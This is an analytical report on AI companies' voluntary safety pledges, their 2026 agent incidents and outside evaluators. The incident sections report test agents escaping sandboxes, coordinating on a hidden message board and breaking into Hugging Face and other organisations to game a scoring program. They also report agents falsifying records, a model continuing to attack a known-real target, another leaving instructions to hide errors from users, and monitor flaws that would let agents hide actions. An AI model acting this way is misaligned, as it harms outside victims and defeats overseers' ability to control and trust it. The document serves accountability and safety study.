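The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. The same four companies gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the index as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting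 alternative.

The index covers more than promises. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and a survey of the companies. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F. The scores below compare this edition, the latest, with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published a year earlier:

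| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 (F) | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.87 (D−) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) |

Most companies that appear in both editions improved slightly, while xAI fell sharply. The small changes may mean little, because the institute revised some of the indicators and the grades depend on the panel's judgement. Companies got their lowest marks, none above a D+, for existential safety, which covers how they plan to keep control of much more powerful AI.

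The institute is not neutral. Max Tegmark, who co-founded it, and Stuart Russell, who sat on the panel, both signed the 2014 warning. The four companies that did not return the survey have four of the five lowest scores. They may be less safe, but the panel also had less evidence about them.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem over the next four years. Computing power is expensive, and safety researchers have to compete for it with colleagues building new products. Keeping this promise would therefore cost OpenAI much more than publishing a policy.

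The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

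In reply, Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". That summer, after US senators asked about the pledge, OpenAI said it was committed to devoting at least 20% of its computing resources to safety across the company.

This promise is broader than the original. Safety across the whole company can include filters and monitoring for existing products, which OpenAI would need anyway. The original promise was for research on controlling future AI systems, which brings in little revenue in the meantime. OpenAI could keep the new promise without giving that research more than it had before.

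The promise was also smaller than it looked, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total grew tenfold, 20% of the old amount would be 2% of the new one. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time to keep its promise. But the team that was supposed to use the computing power no longer exists, and OpenAI gave outsiders no way to check how much went to the research.

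### The elections accord

In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI-generated content in elections. They made eight commitments, including to detect and label such content, work with outside experts and tell the public what they were doing. That year's elections were a natural time for observers to ask for results.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined three chances the companies had to report their progress. About 85% of them answered a letter from Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Fewer than half sent an update for the accord's own website, and 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times.

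The companies had promised to be open, so those that did not report broke at least that part of the accord, even if they stayed silent to protect their security. The companies that did respond covered only about two-thirds of the commitments on average.

Some answers were more specific than others. Google described its work on media literacy and a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not explain what the teams did. Stability AI cited its membership of an industry group without describing any contribution to it.

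The Brennan Center accepted all these claims at face value, because the accord gave outsiders no way to verify them and set no common measures of success. The Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election. This doesn't show that the accord worked, because the danger in 2024 may have been smaller than people feared.

### Were the kept promises the cheap ones?

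The scores that Wang and colleagues gave for individual promises are the best place to look for a pattern:

| Promise | Companies that earned the point (of 16) | Frontier Model Forum members (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 | 6 |
| Join a forum on safety standards | 16 | 6 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 | 6 |
| Publish safety tests for severe risks | 5 | 5 |
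| Test for every risk named in the commitments | 2 | 2 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 | 1 |
| Run an insider threat programme | 1 | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 | 0 |

The promises that almost every company kept were very easy to fulfill. Reporting what a model can do also advertises it. Every company earned the point for joining a forum by joining the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government-run group whose members did not have to reveal anything sensitive. Companies did much worse on promises that took more work or gave outsiders more influence.

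This pattern is partly due to how the researchers measured it. They counted only what companies published, so a promise to publish something was bound to score higher than a promise to do something in private. It is fairer to compare two promises that both involve publishing. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but only five published safety tests for severe risks such as biological weapons. However, most of the companies that build the largest models are among those five, including every member of the Frontier Model Forum except Microsoft, whose score was based on Phi-4, a fairly small model.

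The stronger evidence against those companies is the gaps in their testing. Of the six, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every danger they had promised to. Google's tests covered weapons and social harms but not what happens when models use tools, and Microsoft's left out self-replication. These companies had already published descriptions of their tests, so secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the gaps.

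Cost doesn't fully explain which promises companies keep. Helping citizens to understand AI is cheap for a large company, yet no company earned the point for it, perhaps because the promise was so vague. The eight companies whose models produced sound or images averaged 84% on marking AI-generated content, which takes substantial engineering. Most of them were on the steering committee of an industry group that had developed a common standard. This suggests that companies are more likely to keep a moderately costly promise when they know exactly what to do and their competitors are doing it too.

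Companies were worst at keeping their most expensive promises. OpenAI replaced its pledge of computing power with a broader one, and the leading companies weakened their pledges to pause. Such a promise brings good publicity at once, but its cost comes later, if at all. If the cost does arise, the company must either pay it in full or change a promise that nobody can enforce.

Anthropic was an exception when it gave up a Pentagon contract to keep a limit it had set for itself. It refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions because it objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, though the panel for the 2026 index criticised some of its other military work. OpenAI also shelved a model in 2026 without having promised to, so a company's promises are a poor guide to when it will sacrifice its own interests for safety. A pledge to admit embedded evaluators, for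 example, requires little sacrifice until one of them finds a reason to delay a release.

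## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about the companies' safeguards?

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers. The incidents tested two of the five conditions, detection and adoption. Somebody had to notice that a safeguard had failed, and each company then had to decide how much time and money to spend on preventing a repeat.

### The attack on Hugging Face

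In July, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym exercises to measure how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It ran the tests without some of the safeguards in its products so that it could measure the models' full abilities. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

Some of the agents reached the internet anyway and found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared server. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and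 files on the server between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were trying to cheat on their test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no model had solved and some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents worked out the hidden strings they were supposed to find, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the strings.

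Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, while OpenAI emphasizes their search for solutions. Either way, this was reward hacking, which researchers had described ten years earlier. The attack was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program never ran the check the agents were trying to get around.

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some refused to take part. One stopped because it had no authorisation, then resumed after another agent posted "GO". OpenAI's training had therefore taught some agents where to stop, but a few refusals did little to protect Hugging Face while hundreds of other agents continued.

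The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. They ran code on 41 of its servers, collected passwords and access keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. But it had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists.

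### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its AI-based monitoring system flagged the intrusion, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach. It reported the attack to law enforcement and, on 16 July, to the public, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

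OpenAI discovered its role three days later. A security alert on 19 July led its staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and they warned Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

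OpenAI had received several earlier warnings, which OpenAI lists in its technical report:

- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission.
- 27 June: an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
- 5 July: after agents had crashed a shared server, investigators found that they had also gained administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.
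- 8 July: agents reached the internet again and built a new message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed these signs and failed to act on them. The most important detail for detection is that security staff had connected the message board to the hacking tests by 27 June, yet OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know that the board existed or what the agents' communication meant.

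Before July, OpenAI was already using AI monitors to read its models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work. But it did not run them on the hacking tests, where the models had fewer safeguards and more reason to misbehave. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

That estimate probably overstates how well the older monitors would have done, because OpenAI expanded the system after the attack and used what it had learned to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. Paging the security team would also have helped only if somebody had then stopped the test, which the staff on call had decided against in June. Even so, the main failure here was that OpenAI had a reasonably effective safeguard and had not applied it to some of its riskiest work.

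The computing power needed for monitoring may help to explain this. OpenAI now estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A company that monitors everything therefore has noticeably less left for research, and before July the benefit would have been hard to see.

Almost everything known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues confirmed the scale of the attack and studied the agents' motives, but their work did not cover OpenAI's earlier training incidents or its own investigation. OpenAI has little reason to invent embarrassing mistakes, but it could have left others out.

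### The break-ins that Anthropic found

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar failures. On 23 July, its staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and by the next day they had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. None of the three organisations had contacted Anthropic, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes all three.

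Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helps run such tests. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, including one at a security company.

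The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and kept attacking it. Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest of the three, an internal research model, stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged by this, but warns that three separate accidents are not a controlled comparison.

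The break-ins went unnoticed for so long because they were rare, occurring in only six of the 141,006 runs. If Anthropic's staff had read 1,000 runs picked at random, they would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Occasional checks are therefore nearly useless against failures this rare, and a company has to monitor every run, preferably while it is happening. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

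In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been wrong about where they were. In a later assessment, it conceded that there had also been misalignment. This matters because a company can fix a bad connection by checking its machines, but a model that keeps attacking a company it knows to be real could do harm in many other settings.

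On 4 August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model had internet access by design this time, so a faulty connection could not have been the cause.

OpenAI's agents had also gained access to a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, on 18 June. The company told the government on 10 September. That gap could reflect slow discovery, slow reporting or both.

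| Incident | Date | Who noticed first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | Earliest case in April | Anthropic, in July | At least 88 days in the earliest case before Anthropic contacted the victims, and 3 more before it told the public |
| OpenAI's agents gain access to a Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | 84 days before OpenAI told the government |
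| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 5 days before Hugging Face told the public; 9 before OpenAI told Hugging Face of its likely role; 10 before OpenAI told the public |

The delay was shortest in the incident where the victim was a technology company with good monitoring of its own. A smaller organisation might have learned of the attack months later, or never.

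This table can't include incidents that nobody has noticed, and many others have come to light since July. METR has documented 44 cases in which leading companies' agents misbehaved, for example by escaping from a test, inventing results or working against the user, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of those incidents may have been trivial, but the number suggests that the attack on Hugging Face was unusual mainly for its size.

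### What the companies gave up

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, and that run had still not started on 26 August.

The pause came after Hugging Face had been harmed, but OpenAI had a second reason for it. On 7 August, it had concluded that its next model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the critical threshold in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company insisted its new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. To the extent that Astra was the reason, OpenAI was acting before the model had harmed anyone.

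OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). The pause therefore delayed future models more than it reduced current income. That delay matters a good deal to a company whose rivals release new models every few weeks.

Anthropic made similar sacrifices. It stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of trouble. It kept the tests with outside partners on hold for several weeks, and Reuters reported that they had resumed by 31 August. Anthropic also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. According to OODA Loop, some of these were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring at the end of August.

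Anthropic took one of its measures before it knew of any break-in. From early April, it moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy work, which took priority over research where necessary. Gizmodo points out that Anthropic had decided around the same time not to release its Mythos model to the public because of concerns about hacking. The reorganisation must have been expensive, but it did not lead anyone to check whether the test machines were online, and the first break-in happened in April.

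Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic as the second leading AI company to reveal such a pause. Each company had just discovered break-ins by its own models, so the two pauses don't show that one company's restraint encouraged the other's. But the timing counts against the bleakest version of the race argument, that no company will slow down unless its competitors do. OpenAI announced its pause almost two weeks before Anthropic disclosed its own, when it had no public assurance that its closest competitor was slowing down too.

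OpenAI says it will respond to an unacceptable safety risk with measures that include slowing or stopping development, and it later cited the August pause, which followed the attack, as evidence that it keeps this commitment. That is partly fair, but such a commitment is most useful before the harm occurs. In late June, OpenAI's staff had seen agents behaving in much the same way and let the test continue.

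### The second pause, and what has happened since

The August improvements did not last long. In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident, then stopped training and testing its most capable models. This pause was broader than the first and followed a near miss rather than a serious attack, so by that measure the company had become quicker to stop.

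OpenAI paused training of its frontier AI models for 11 days over security concerns. During the pause, it set teams of agents to work on its own defences, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape from their test environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. The company announced this on 23 October.

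OpenAI said its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that take more effort, and the agents in July had put in a great deal of effort.

Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several more flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

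The pauses were short, so their lasting value depends on what changed during them. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI now bars internet access when it trains its frontier models. OpenAI also requires monitoring whenever a model as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. If a monitor raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

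This last rule directly addresses the mistake of 27 June. The people on call now need a reason to let a test continue, rather than a reason to stop it as they did in June. But OpenAI wrote the rule and can change it, as companies have rewritten their safety frameworks.

### Releases that OpenAI limited or cancelled

OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities when it released the model in September. Anthropic had gone further in April by keeping Mythos from the public. In this case, the two rivals did take similar precautions before criminals could use the models.

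Such restrictions can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a security team from an attacker. Hugging Face had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead. It advised other companies to have a suitable model ready before they need one, but did not take the episode as an argument against safeguards. Giving trusted defenders special access would reduce the problem if AI companies could identify them quickly in an emergency.

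The restriction on Astra may also protect people only temporarily. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable hacking abilities soon. Criminals will then need Astra less, although defenders will have had some extra time to prepare.

The cancelled release is harder to dismiss as a response to public embarrassment. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal safety tests, before any customer had used it. The industry-led approach is supposed to work this way, with experts finding a problem and the company giving up revenue because of it. But OpenAI still had the original Astra to sell, so the decision cost it less than it would have cost a company with nothing else to offer. OpenAI also made the decision only two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when many people were watching. A similar decision in a quiet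 year, with a rival close behind, would be better evidence of what the company will do in future.

### Failed safeguards or successful correction?

One reading of these events is that the safeguards failed and outsiders bore the consequences. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests, yet its staff spent days repairing the damage. Anthropic's victims did not know they had anything to repair. Economic theory predicts such externalities. Several of the precautions that the companies adopted afterwards, such as monitoring hacking tests and checking internet connections, required no scientific advance and could have been in place in June.

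The opposite reading is that the companies found, published and corrected most of their failures before anything very serious happened. The agents stole data and credentials, but nobody has reported an injury or a lasting loss of an essential service. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI published a detailed account of its own mistakes, and Anthropic looked for and disclosed break-ins that no victim had noticed.

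The best evidence for this reading is how quickly the lesson spread. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and by 24 July its main competitor had found three failures of its own in a review that no regulator had to order. The episode also fits Shah's prediction that weaker AI systems would fail first, in ways people could survive and learn from.

Nobody knows how many failures there were, so nobody can say whether the companies have found most of them. Anthropic's review took a day to find break-ins that had gone unnoticed since April, which suggests they were missed mainly because nobody had looked. The September incident shows that OpenAI had not removed the underlying problem, since its models still tried to get out and its containment still had gaps.

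Luck also limited the damage in July. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to hurt anyone, and they acted conspicuously, even crashing a server. OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. But they did try to deceive the scoring program, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records the researchers examined. OpenAI reports that no attempt it saw affected the logs its own monitors rely on. Agents that were better at deception, or had more reason to hide from people, could have done much more damage in the nine days before OpenAI realised what was happening.

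The evidence therefore best supports the optimistic reading of what the companies did once they knew about the problems. They stopped valuable work, told the public a good deal and fixed many of the weaknesses they had found. The evidence is much weaker for the months before, when the warnings were less dramatic and acting on them would have seemed like an unnecessary delay. For a risk whose first serious failure could kill many people, how companies act in those earlier months matters most.

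Both readings also depend on accounts that the companies largely wrote themselves. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI decided which dates and questions the outside researchers could study, and could remove non-public information from what they published. METR wants developers to track agent incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models and analyse the training data.

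## Can outsiders check the companies without a law behind them?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans for embedded evaluators, who would see much more of a company's daily work than the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. Six companies, including these two, also promised at the White House to let outsiders assess their safety controls. The companies agreed to all this voluntarily, so they set most of the terms.

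### What an outside check needs

Outsiders who check an AI company need expertise, access, independence and freedom to publish. A surveyor who inspects a house for a buyer likewise has to recognise dry rot, get under the floorboards to look for it, have no stake in the sale and be free to tell the buyer about it.

Outside testers need expertise because a less skilled team might dismiss a dangerous flaw as harmless. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tests OpenAI's models under a voluntary agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's staff found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The staff first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Then they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent itself, and the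 attack worked about half the time.

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. But a tester who only sends prompts to a model can't see what happened during its training. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, the model began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users. OpenAI published this finding itself, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Someone who tested only the finished model might never have learned of those instructions.

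An evaluator loses independence if it checks its own work or must write a favourable report to win its next contract. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that reviews controls it helped to design. Her example describes the problem fairly, although she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and could gain business from stricter rules on who may carry them out.

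Freedom to publish has often been the weakest part of these arrangements. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, but they also approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR and Redwood Research had less freedom in their pilot review at OpenAI that summer. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they gave the company a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Readers of such a summary can't tell whether the company removed a trade secret or the most serious finding.

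### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its scheme on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic gave six METR researchers company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. The researchers can assess the company's models, safety practices and incidents, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

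METR doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of how its models work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR can tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

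Anthropic is creating three tiers of outside evaluators, and most will have less freedom than METR, so far the only one in the top tier. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval.

Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair for access but not for authority, because bank inspectors work for a regulator and the bank can't remove them.

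### Four organisations at OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November divide the work among four organisations:

- Apollo Research asks whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed.
- Transluce looks for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main stage of training.
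- Goodfire studies the calculations inside models to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

Goodfire is acting more as a consultant than an auditor, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

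Apollo's task is the most precisely defined. A team of six will spend four months on four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests don't provoke subversion, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI intends this work to complement its safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Because the claims are narrow, Apollo can say clearly whether the evidence supports each one, but it may miss a danger that none of them covers.

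The arrangements at the two companies differ most in what the evaluators can see and whom they can talk to:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Models, risk management, safety practices and incidents | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods |
| Internal access | Broadly similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
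| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publishing | No prior approval | Two reports, with extra conditions on anything employees say |
| What the company can have removed | Customer data, privileged legal material, some details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
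| Telling readers about removals | METR can describe them and say whether it agrees | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo will also list the questions it couldn't assess. These are better terms than METR and Redwood had in the summer.

The conditions on publishing what employees say could still keep important information from the public. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager gave a spoken order to ignore an alert. Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it makes decisions that left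 no written record hard to report.

METR's work at OpenAI covers a narrow subject, but METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen training run and the agreed access. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test the company's monitors again.

### Altman's September pledge

Altman had promised more than this on 12 September, when he pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic and that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be free to talk to employees. None of the four can read staff messages on Slack. If an unapproved employee contacts an Apollo researcher, the researcher must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial, according to Boise State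 Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The lack of Slack access matters because poor internal communication was partly why OpenAI missed the warnings it had before the attack on Hugging Face. Internal messages are the obvious place to look for that kind of failure. An evaluator who studied only training records might have found the agents' message board without learning that the people in charge had never heard of it.

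OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving assessors "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

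That description may be accurate, but employees can normally talk to their colleagues without asking first. Anthropic's arrangement comes much closer to the one Altman described. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme and thinks the company chose good partners, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet the September pledge. He points out that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord without mentioning that pledge. The Accord calls only for independent assessments, which are much easier to deliver. OpenAI describes this as a first phase, so it could still give evaluators the access Altman promised.

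### The three dismissed researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who feel safe talking to them, and a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about whether they do. On 1 October, the company said it had "parted ways" with three people for mishandling sensitive information. The three were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that the alleged violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

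Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote on 8 October that OpenAI had fired him, citing how he communicated with METR, but had not explained what he had said wrong, or when, and had put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor what agents think.

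Balesni, one of three AI safety researchers fired by OpenAI, said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean leaking intellectual property, which he denied (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had carefully removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They feared that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

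OpenAI rejected this account. It said its investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not say more specifically what the three had done.

Both sides have an interest in having their own version believed, and the public evidence is too limited to decide between them. Some of it favours OpenAI. In September, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he could say so. He also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but about five weeks later the two signed a new agreement. But a company can tolerate public criticism and still punish employees who give outsiders technical details.

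Whoever is right, employees now know that contact with an evaluator can contribute to a dismissal. If they aren't sure what they can share, many will share less. Apollo's list of approved employees is restrictive, but it may reassure the people on it that they can talk.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September extends the idea of outside assessment beyond Anthropic and OpenAI to Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. It is one page long and describes four layers of control:

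1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal and external reviewers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

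Large banks and public companies use similar layers, because managers shouldn't be the only judges of whether their own controls work. Several groups have to miss a failure before it reaches the public. But the groups are not fully independent. If the internal team gives the auditor incomplete records, both may give the board committee the same reassuring account.

The Accord's wording leaves the companies a lot of room. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that it says companies "should" implement the four layers and that it has no legal weight. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the signatories as writing that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", so the Accord is more than a suggestion. But it contains no penalties and names no agency to supervise the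 companies. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that it sets no qualifications or standards of independence for auditors, no testing methods and no duty to publish the results. A company could therefore keep the promise with either a six-month investigation or a brief review that nobody outside ever reads.

The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* says the four layers don't go much further than what leading companies had already promised, such as the outside testing in the 2023 White House commitments. The newsletter says the signatories' agreement to meet regularly to set safety standards may be more important. If this agreement protects them from antitrust claims, they could discuss the coordinated slowdown that Amodei wants. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly, so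 the companies have reason to want that protection.

On 3 December, the companies agreed with the Trump administration to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. By the January deadline, each company also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance, CNA (2026) reports.

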